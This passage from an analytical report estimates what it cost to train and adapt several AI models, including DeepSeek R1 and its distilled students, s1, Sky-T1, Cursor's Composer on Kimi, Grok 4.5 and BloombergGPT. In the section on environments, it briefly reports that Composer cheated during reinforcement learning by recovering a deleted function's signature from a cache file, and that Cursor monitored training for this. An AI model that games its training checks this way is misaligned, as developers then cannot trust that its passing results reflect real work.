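| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The estimate assumed 4,000 tokens per answer and eight operations per parameter for each token, and came to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes it. It would be 17% of the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so the 20% in the Commission study is slightly too high even on the original assumptions.

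Epoch AI's estimate of the number of answers was 100 times too high, but its estimate of the dollar cost was only five times too high, because it also overestimated efficiency by assuming that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining did. With the disclosed number of answers, and still assuming 4,000 tokens each, R1-Zero needed about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Over 101,000 chip-hours, that is a twentieth of the speed the same type of chip reached in pretraining. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is possible because they grew much longer during training, it is about an eighth. Either way, the utilisation falls within the 1–10% range in the appendix to Denain and Wu's article.

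The share therefore depends on the unit. R1-Zero took nearly 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, but probably less than 1% as many operations. Chip-hours are the better guide to the cost of turning a V3 into an R1, and the estimate should be 5% rather than 20%. But that figure describes one early reasoning model, and later developers, such as Reflection AI with Beam, have spent far more on this stage.

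### DeepSeek's wider spending

DeepSeek is much larger than the cost of either run suggests. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s in early 2025, with many of the weaker H20 chips on order. It puts the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. OODA Loop's summary of SemiAnalysis's work, also titled *DeepSeek Debates*, instead gives about 50,000 chips of this generation, $1.3 billion for servers and more than $500 million spent on the chips themselves.

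These are outside estimates. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, which also uses them for trading, and DeepSeek uses some of them to serve its customers. So the $1.6 billion is not the cost of R1, just as the $800 million spent on the cluster was not the cost of GPT-4.

Owning 20,000 chips is consistent with the $5.6 million figure, which is the rental cost of V3's training run. V3 and R1 together took 2.9 million chip-hours, which 20,000 chips can provide in about six days. At the $26,000 per chip implied by OODA Loop's figures, buying the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost roughly $53 million, nine or ten times the rental cost.

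DeepSeek has not said how much it spent on those experiments. Allowing about twice the cost of the final runs, as suggested earlier for a follower that wants a single model, would bring the total for V3 and R1 to around $12 million. Allowing four to eight times that cost, as for a whole research programme, would bring it to between $23 million and $47 million. Both multiples are based on other companies' accounts, and DeepSeek's actual spending could be well outside these estimates.

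### R1's answers as training data

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models on the roughly 805,000 examples it had prepared for R1. About three-quarters of the examples were mathematics and programming problems with worked reasoning. The full set averaged 5,355 tokens per example, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained the models on it for two or three passes. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models.

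Four of the six students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The last column prices two and a half passes at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Fine-tuning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | – |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | $3,300 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | $1,500 |
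| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | $730 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | $160 |

Even the smallest student, which took about $160 of computing to train, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME and 74.6% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would score 25%, the same student was well behind GPT-4o's 49.9%.

The two smallest of the six distilled models began from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already trained further on mathematical text, while the 14B and 32B models began from the general versions of Qwen2.5. The choice of base model matters at larger sizes too. The distilled Llama 70B scored slightly lower than the distilled Qwen 32B on AIME but three points higher on GPQA Diamond.

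The fine-tuning took only 0.05–0.07% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, counting repeated passes over the examples. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 4,200 times as many as in R1's examples. Pretraining the 32B model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than pretraining V3, and would cost $5.5 million at the same prices.

Adding the earlier steps one at a time changes the cost of the 32B student by a factor of more than 3,000:

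| What the figure counts | Running total |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning run | $3,300 |
| Creating the 805,000 examples | $13,000 |
| The rest of R1's training | $297,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.9 million |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | $11.4 million |

This figure still covers only final runs. Doubling it to allow for experiments would give about $23 million. However, both base models have many other uses, and most of that money would have been spent anyway.

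The second row of the table applies to an outsider who wanted to repeat the work in 2025. DeepSeek released the models but not the training examples, so the outsider would have had to generate them. At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million output tokens, generating 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $9,500, close to the $10,000 in DeepSeek's own accounts and three times the cost of fine-tuning the largest Qwen student. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

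### s1 and Sky-T1

Two university projects from early 2025 became known for even smaller sums. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. News reports put the cost at under $50. Sceptics cite this result as evidence that the base model could already reason. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, made Sky-T1 by fine-tuning the same model on 17,000 examples from QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, and said it could be trained for $450.

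The chip-hours used support these claims. The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 7 chip-hours, which cost $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Sky-T1 took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 chip-hours, which cost $304 at the same rate and $450 at the roughly $3 that the Berkeley group assumed.

What the advertised prices omit is large by comparison:

| Cost line | s1 | Sky-T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $14 | $304 |
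| Teacher's outputs | about $700 | about $200 |
| Largest disclosed side experiment | $790 | – |
| Pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |

The s1 team first collected about 59,000 problems and Gemini's reasoning for all of them, then chose the best 1,000. In the table, the cost of all 59,000 answers, and of Sky-T1's 17,000, is based on R1's average answer length and launch price. The actual cost may have been lower, but generating the answers still required running the teacher model. The team also trained a model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as the final run, and brought little improvement.

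Including these items, s1 cost about $1,500 in computing instead of $14, not counting smaller trials or salaries. A university group can afford either sum. The expensive parts are the base model and the teacher, which s1's budget did not cover. No budget of this size would have produced a reasoning model if companies had not already made both available. The low cost also depends on knowing which 1,000 examples to use. A newcomer can copy the published set for free, but someone working on an unfamiliar subject would have to repeat the search.

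### How much distillation saves

Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's answers is cheaper and more effective than training it with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, much as it had trained R1-Zero. The model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the model fine-tuned on R1's answers. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of this experiment. If chip-hours grew in proportion to active parameters, the reinforcement learning took about 87,000 chip-hours and cost about $175,000, some 13 times as much as generating the examples and fine-tuning on them.

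It is harder to say how much pretraining the teacher's answers replace. Epoch AI compared the Qwen students with ordinary models and found that distillation improved GPQA Diamond scores as much as a several-fold increase in pretraining compute would, and MATH scores as much as an increase of several orders of magnitude. The MATH figure, like the older gains on that test, probably reflects the test more than general ability.

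Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a broad set of abilities several-fold, probably less than tenfold. As evidence, it cites Olmo 3, which outscored the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts. These savings in tokens and parameters don't convert neatly into compute.

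Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities, and the Qwen scores are consistent with this. From R1 to the smallest Qwen student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scores fall by 13 percentage points on MATH-500, 38 on GPQA Diamond and 51 on AIME. A forecaster who looked only at MATH-500 would conclude that the student is nearly as good as R1.

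The 32B student performs strongly, but compared with R1 it saves much more memory than computation. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the student needs about a twentieth of the memory. However, R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the student does almost as much calculation per token.

Distillation also doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning. A model that must work through long tasks in many different settings usually has to learn from its own mistakes there, and a teacher model's transcripts can't supply all of that experience. Epoch AI therefore expects companies that distil from a rival to keep building their own practice environments and paying for their own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek deliberately left reinforcement learning out of its distilled Qwen models, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially.

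### Collecting answers from Claude

An outsider can copy R1's distillation method with any model that gives written answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning of the Qwen models on finished text, which any paying customer receives. Epoch AI instead describes the Qwen models as having learned from R1's probabilities for each possible token, which a company selling access to a model can easily withhold.

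Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that each exchange had 10,000 tokens, which gives a total of 100 billion tokens, about 23 times as many as in the dataset used to train the Qwen students. The commentator Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

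If all 100 billion tokens were output tokens, they would cost about $220,000 at R1's launch price, or $6 million at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1. The higher figure is about 4% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, so the purchase would pay for itself if the answers replaced even a modest part of the company's experiments.

After R1's release, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not completely rule out such copying, but said that other laboratories' replications suggested the training method works without OpenAI's outputs.

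DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. Most developers who train on recent web pages also include such answers unintentionally, and no cost estimate can include the value their models gain from them. Comparisons of models' favourite words and phrases have suggested links in several directions, including from DeepSeek to Anthropic, but Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is.

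Developers can make extraction harder by hiding the reasoning and showing only the result. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and showed users a summary. This matters because, according to Epoch AI, R1's fine-tuning stage is evidence that a limited number of full reasoning examples can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. A company can also reserve its strongest models for its own use or for selected customers, but it loses sales by doing so.

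Neither measure affects teacher models that are already public. R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, and DeepSeek cannot hide the reasoning of those copies or cut off access to them. Restrictions on closed models can therefore keep followers from learning the newest abilities cheaply, but they do not raise the cost of reaching R1's level.

### Cheaper teachers in 2026

The most widely reported cost figures for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's newer models are for running them, not for training them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the average cost of completing a task in its benchmarks in August 2026. 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* reports these results:

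| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.03 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $0.86 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 |

A low running cost is no evidence of a low training cost. Running cost depends on the model's active parameters, the length of its answers and the seller's profit margin, and a developer may spend more on training to make a model cheap to run. DeepSeek has continued to work on running costs; *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, focuses on compressing the information about earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory as it writes.

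A teacher model's running costs set the price of its answers. V4-Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, about an eighth of R1's price at launch. Generating 4.3 billion tokens with it would cost $1,200 instead of $9,500, so a developer could now create a collection of answers as large as R1's and fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on it for about $4,500. Fine-tuning would again account for most of the cost.

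DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). If it lists, accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai could show how much it spends beyond the final training runs whose costs it has chosen to publish.

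## Cursor's Composer: when adaptation costs more than the base model

Fine-tuning in the projects that distilled R1 took well under 1% of the compute used to train their base models. Cursor, which sells software for programming with AI, built its models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor says the adaptation took several times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model.

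Cursor wanted its own model because it relies on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also its competitors, and this limits its freedom to set prices (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). It released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the base model, which users soon worked out was Kimi.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in detail but gives no token counts, chip-hours or costs. The team first compared three open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. Kimi scored 83.2% on questions about programming knowledge, the highest of the three, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. DeepSeek's model was better at predicting Cursor's private code and at keeping track of edits to a file.

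Cursor deliberately ignored the three models' scores as coding agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Reinforcement learning can change those scores so much that they are of little use for predicting how the finished model will perform. A forecaster who tests an open model only on the final task may therefore underestimate how well it could perform after a large adaptation.

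Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It used most of the compute in this stage on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 in a shorter phase and followed with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. During the run, the loss on Cursor's private code fell by about the same amount with each doubling of training.

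Cursor used a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, to test whether a lower loss leads to a better agent. It continued the model's pretraining with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. Versions with a lower loss earned a higher reward. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, but the chess experiments described earlier showed the same relationship.

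During reinforcement learning, Composer attempted each coding problem several times in a close copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools as customers' sessions. Cursor scored the results and updated all the model's parameters, never using the same problem twice. If an attempt grew too long, the model summarised its progress and continued from the summary, which also received the final reward. The average score rose during training. The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts also rose, although Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning often fails to improve it.

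The finished model improved on its base by very different amounts on different tests:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

CursorBench uses tasks from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported bugs. CursorBench is probably more realistic than the public tests, but it is also closest to what Cursor trained for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi. An adaptation costing tens of millions of dollars could therefore look like a large advance or almost none, depending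 on which test defines the capability threshold.

### Three times the base, then 5.7 times

On 20 March 2026, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's training, according to Digital Applied (2026). His phrase refers to all the compute, although The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pretraining.

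In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same version of Kimi. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". Build Fast with AI and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* report the same figure, and BestHub reads the accompanying chart as giving 7.5% each to Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.

These shares mean that Cursor used about 3 times the base model's compute for Composer 2 (75 ÷ 25) and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5 (85 ÷ 15). Both ratios are far above the one-third at which European guidelines start to treat a company that adapts a model as the provider of a new one. The first ratio is approximate because it relies on a base share of "about a quarter". It would be 4 if the share were 20%, or 2.3 if it were 30%. Outsiders cannot check the share for either model, and Cursor had a reason to emphasise its own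 contribution after being criticised for not naming the base model.

We can turn the ratios into totals by estimating the compute used to train Kimi. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) gives about 15 trillion training tokens for K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, the standard formula yields 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's chart shows equal shares for K2 and K2.5, which implies that K2 took about the same amount and the whole base about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

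| | Compute | Cost at pretraining utilisation | Cost if half is reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, including K2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $9 million | – |
| Cursor's work on Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $28 million | $62 million |
| Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $52 million | $118 million |

The first cost column assumes, as in earlier examples, that H100s cost $2 an hour and run at 35% utilisation. The second assumes that half of Cursor's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation. Cursor has not disclosed the real split or whether it measures compute in operations or chip-hours. If it means chip-hours, the first column is the better guide. But Cursor probably calculated Kimi's share from the model's size and token count, which would give operations, so the true cost is likely closer to the second.

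If the 15 trillion tokens cover K2 and K2.5 together, every figure in the table halves. Cursor trained on Nvidia's newer B300 chips with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which might halve the costs again. Composer 2.5 could therefore have cost Cursor from $13 million to $118 million, and Composer 2 from $7 million to $62 million.

The estimate for Composer 2.5 also implies a surprisingly large number of tokens. At eight operations per parameter per token for reinforcement learning, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 130 trillion tokens, more than eight times K2.5's 15 trillion. The actual number may be much lower, because the formula leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute when a single attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

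All these figures exclude experiments because Robinson was describing only the final model. Doubling the cost to allow for them, as suggested earlier for a large adaptation, would bring Composer 2's cost to between $55 million and $125 million on the table's assumptions.

Cursor may have repeated the continued pretraining for Composer 2.5 instead of building on Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) from the one used for Composer 2. If Cursor did repeat the pretraining, its work on the two models together took nearly nine times as much compute as training the base model. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, against 52.2% for Composer 2. It also beat Composer 2 by 6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and nearly 8 on Terminal-Bench.

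### Environments, staff, data and the licence

A coding agent needs a working computer for every attempt at a task, whereas a short program can check the answer to a maths problem. Cursor gave each attempt its own virtual machine with a complete programming set-up, including a web browser. Each of its clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also ran a second copy of its product's servers so that tools such as code search behaved as they do for customers.

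These machines run on ordinary processors, so a count of training FLOP leaves them out. Cursor hasn't published what they cost. If 100,000 machines ran for 30 days at five cents an hour each, they would cost $3.6 million. That is small compared with the estimates above, but more than a university group could afford.

Creating the tasks may cost more than running them. As Composer improves, it solves most of its training tasks and learns little more from them, so Cursor has to keep making harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. Composer sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, so Cursor also had to monitor the training for this.

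Some environments for a later model, Grok 4.5, would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Two hundred engineers working for two months would cost $11 million at $330,000 a year, the median pay in the GPT-4 estimate. Cursor's engineers instead specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environments. This replaced much of the salary bill with the cost of running the agents, which Cursor hasn't disclosed.

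The technical report lists 54 people on the research team. At the same median pay, they would cost about $18 million a year, or $9 million for the half-year between Cursor's first Composer and Composer 2. The true figure is probably higher, because staff are likely to hold shares and investors were discussing valuing the company at more than $50 billion.

Cursor relied on a cloud company, Fireworks AI, for part of its infrastructure. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks generated the model's attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the model, which came to a few gigabytes for a trillion parameters. Others adapting a model could rent the same kind of service, but the price would include the provider's profit.

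Moonshot's statement on the launch, quoted by Willison (2026), describes Cursor's use of Kimi through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". The financial terms are not public. Digital Applied reports that Kimi's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor was reportedly above that threshold by November 2025, having passed $1 billion in annual revenue, or about $83 million a month. An estimate based on compute would leave out any licence fee, which may have been nothing or a substantial sum.

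Product data is the hardest item to price. Cursor can release a version of Composer to its customers, use their reactions as a reward and ship an improved version several times a day. A developer without customers can't buy this feedback at any price per token. The nearest thing to a valuation is SpaceX's April 2026 agreement to pay Cursor $10 billion for a training partnership if it did not buy the whole company for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). The $10 billion would also have paid for staff time and perhaps compensated Cursor for a failed sale, so it is a very loose upper limit on the data's value.

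### What Cursor saved by starting from Kimi

The free base model saved Cursor about $9 million in final pretraining runs, by the estimates above. Including the earlier allowances for a follower's experiments raises the saving to $18 million for a single model, or $37 million to $74 million for a whole research programme.

Cursor also saved time and avoided a large risk. Pretraining the base model took about 4.6 million chip-hours at the assumed speed, or 94 days on a cluster of 2,048 H100s. That is more than half the time between the first Composer and Composer 2. A pretraining run can produce a disappointing model, but Cursor could test three finished models and choose one before committing a large sum.

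The percentage saved depends on how much training the adapter adds:

| Adaptation | Compute added, relative to the base | Share of the combined total saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 0.0006 | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1, in chip-hours | 0.05 | 95% |
| Composer 2 | 3 | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.7 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 with ten times Composer 2.5's total | 66 | 1.5% |

The last row is hypothetical, but it matches the compute Cursor planned to use next. At that scale, a free copy of Kimi would have saved almost nothing.

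### Training with SpaceX

When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it said it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The partnership gave it access to the Colossus cluster that SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, uses to train Grok. A month later, when Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said the two companies were training a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

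If "total" includes the compute behind Kimi, ten times as much is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same H100 prices, this would take about 308 million chip-hours and cost $620 million, a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The cost would be half that if the lower figure for Kimi's tokens is right.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said at a company conference in June that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters, was general-purpose rather than limited to programming, and had been trained from scratch on more than 100,000 chips, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026). He expected to release it within weeks. On 8 July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as trained alongside Cursor. Grok 4.5 is almost certainly the model Truell described, although Cursor didn't say in its announcement of Grok 4.5 that the model was trained from scratch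 or how much compute it used.

It is less clear how much of the pretraining Cursor did. In a post collected by Backlist, Elon Musk wrote that a Grok foundation model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, with a lot of Cursor data added in "supplementary training". Cursor says it contributed trillions of tokens, covering customers' work with code and agents. SpaceXAI may therefore have done the general pretraining alone and added Cursor's data afterwards. In that case, the partners together trained a model from scratch, but Cursor's part closely resembled continued pretraining.

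The published results can't show how much Cursor gained from the switch. Musk called Grok 4.5 comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. Cursor excluded CursorBench, the test on which Composer had improved most over Kimi, from the comparison because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, paying in shares at a valuation of $60 billion, and Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue by the end of September, according to 凤凰网科技's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product has been called Grok Build since 30 November. Its flagship model in early December was Grok 4.7, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026).

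The next model, Grok 4.8, has 2.5 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). It had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning by 10 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of the training software. A company that adapts open models can avoid only some of this engineering. Cursor, for example, wrote much of its own training software for Composer.

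Cursor still sells its adapted model, Composer 2.5, which is the newest Composer. In July the company promised more models of that size. It charges $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5 and $6 for Grok 4.5, so customers have a reason to use the smaller model for routine programming.

### When an adapter should switch

A free base model saves an adapter a smaller share of its budget as that budget grows, but even a 1.5% saving is better than none. Switching to its own base makes sense only if the adapter can pretrain one that gets more out of the remaining budget than any model it can download.

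An adapter with a growing budget may reach that point because it normally inherits the size and design of its base model. Cursor could train Kimi for longer, but Kimi would still have 32 billion active parameters. According to the technical report, Composer 2 is probably smaller than the closed models it competes with. Cursor's 85% share for Composer 2.5 is also far above the reinforcement learning share that worked best in the chess experiments. But the 85% includes continued pretraining, and the chess models were tiny, so the comparison only weakly suggests that Cursor had outgrown its base model.

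Moving to a larger open-weight model is usually the cheaper solution. A company that does this keeps its data, practice tasks and software, but it has to repeat the training, because improvements to one model's parameters do not carry over to another's. Repeating it at Composer 2.5's scale would cost Cursor about another $52 million, compared with $620 million for the planned model. The company also depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models under terms it can accept.

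A company that adapts an existing model for a single specialist ability has the least to gain from pretraining a new one. Composer 2 came within three points of GPT-5.4 on CursorBench without a new base model. Grok 4.5, by contrast, was Cursor's first model meant for more than software engineering, and the company trained it on a broader mixture that included research papers and other professional work. A company can sell a broader model to more kinds of customer, which helps to pay for the pretraining.

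Few companies that adapt existing models will have the option of training from scratch instead. The planned model would take three and a half years to train on 10,000 H100s. Cursor switched to training from scratch only after a company with a cluster equivalent to a million H100s offered to share it. That company then bought Cursor.

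## BloombergGPT and Thomson Reuters: specialist models by each route

Cursor could check much of its model's work by running code, but in finance and law, experts often have to judge the answers, which makes a specialist model harder to train and test. Bloomberg and Thomson Reuters both sell information to professionals and own large archives in their fields. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch and described it in March 2023. Thomson Reuters adapted an open-weight model from Alibaba and launched it as Thomson in August 2026.

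### Bloomberg's data and final run

BloombergGPT is a dense model with 50.6 billion parameters. Its training collection contains 709 billion tokens, 51% of them from financial text and 49% from general text from public sources (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). The financial text is mostly web pages, which make up 42% of the whole collection. News makes up another 5%, company filings 2%, and Bloomberg's own journalism less than 1%.

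The supply of financial text limited the project. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the optimal amount of training data for Bloomberg's compute budget was about 1.1 trillion tokens. Bloomberg could have added more general text, but it did not want financial text to fall below half of the total.

The final run used 569 billion tokens and took about 53 days on 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or 650,000 chip-hours. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open project, puts the cost at $2.67 million, or about $4.10 per chip-hour. Wu and colleagues count 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP, while the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.73 × 10²³. To save memory, their software discarded intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass. This raises the count to eight operations per parameter per token, which explains nearly all of the difference.

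The paper has nine authors, who reused software from the BLOOM project. At the median pay of $330,000 used in the GPT-4 estimate, nine people would cost about $3 million a year, slightly more than the final run.

### Abandoned and restarted runs

Bloomberg budgeted 1.3 million chip-hours and planned to reserve about 30% for failures and restarts. The paper includes an unusually frank log of how the team used the chip-hours.

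In the first run, the model read the financial documents in date order so that it would learn the newest facts last. After about a week, progress had almost stopped, so the team abandoned the run, shuffled the data and started again. After 4.5 days of the second run, the gradients, which determine how far each step adjusts the parameters, began to grow, and the error on held-out text jumped. The team went back to saved copies of the model and tried four fixes, including smaller adjustments and more precise arithmetic, but none worked. It also found a bug that was wrongly pushing some parameters towards zero.

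The third run started from scratch with 11 changes. It went smoothly for 42 days, though the team never established which change was responsible. When the error stopped falling, the team discarded about a week of training and tried six variations from earlier points in the run, then stopped with a fifth of the data unused.

The log gives step numbers and the time per step, about 32.5 seconds, which is enough to estimate much of the lost compute:

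| Abandoned work | Training steps | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Run with documents in date order | about 26,000 | 120,000 |
| Second run and its four fixes | at least 22,500 | at least 104,000 |
| Week discarded from the third run | 17,700 | 82,000 |
| Training past the version finally chosen | 6,800 | 31,000 |
| Total | at least 73,000 | at least 337,000 |

The abandoned work therefore took at least half as much compute as the successful path. The true figure is higher, because the log omits the length of several side branches. Wu and colleagues say they were nearing the end of their budget when they stopped, so the whole project may have used close to 1.3 million chip-hours. These figures imply a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 on the final run, and a total compute cost of $4 million to $5.3 million. The multiplier is consistent with the earlier allowance of about 2 for a follower that wants one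 model, and is far below the company-wide multipliers of OpenAI and Z.ai.

### GPT-4 on Bloomberg's tests

Wu and colleagues found that BloombergGPT did much better on financial tasks than three open models, GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM, even though BLOOM had used 2.2 times as much training compute. This suggests that specialist data helped more on these tasks than a larger general model would have.

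OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Bloomberg's paper. Bloomberg kept its model private, so *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT using Bloomberg's published scores. GPT-4 scored 76% against BloombergGPT's 43% on questions that require calculations from companies' earnings reports. It also led by 88% to 75% in judging the sentiment of financial news and posts, and by 86% to 82% in classifying headlines about gold. BloombergGPT did better, by 61% to 57%, at identifying the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements.

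These scores show that a customer could soon buy better performance on most of these tasks without any specialist training. They don't show that the financial data was useless, because GPT-4 had other advantages. Its final training run cost about 30 times as much as BloombergGPT's at cloud prices, and OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, while BloombergGPT had only been pretrained. Bloomberg had also drawn its own random samples from some of the public datasets, so the two models did not always answer the same questions. Nobody outside Bloomberg could repeat its 12 internal tests, which were closest to the work it wanted the model to do.

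### From Qwen to Thomson

Thomson Reuters began with Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion parameters per token and had already learned to follow instructions and reason. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, report the time that each stage took on Nvidia's B200 chips:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's values | 210 | 0.2% |
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | 41% |
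| Preference tuning, two rounds | 1,000 | 1% |
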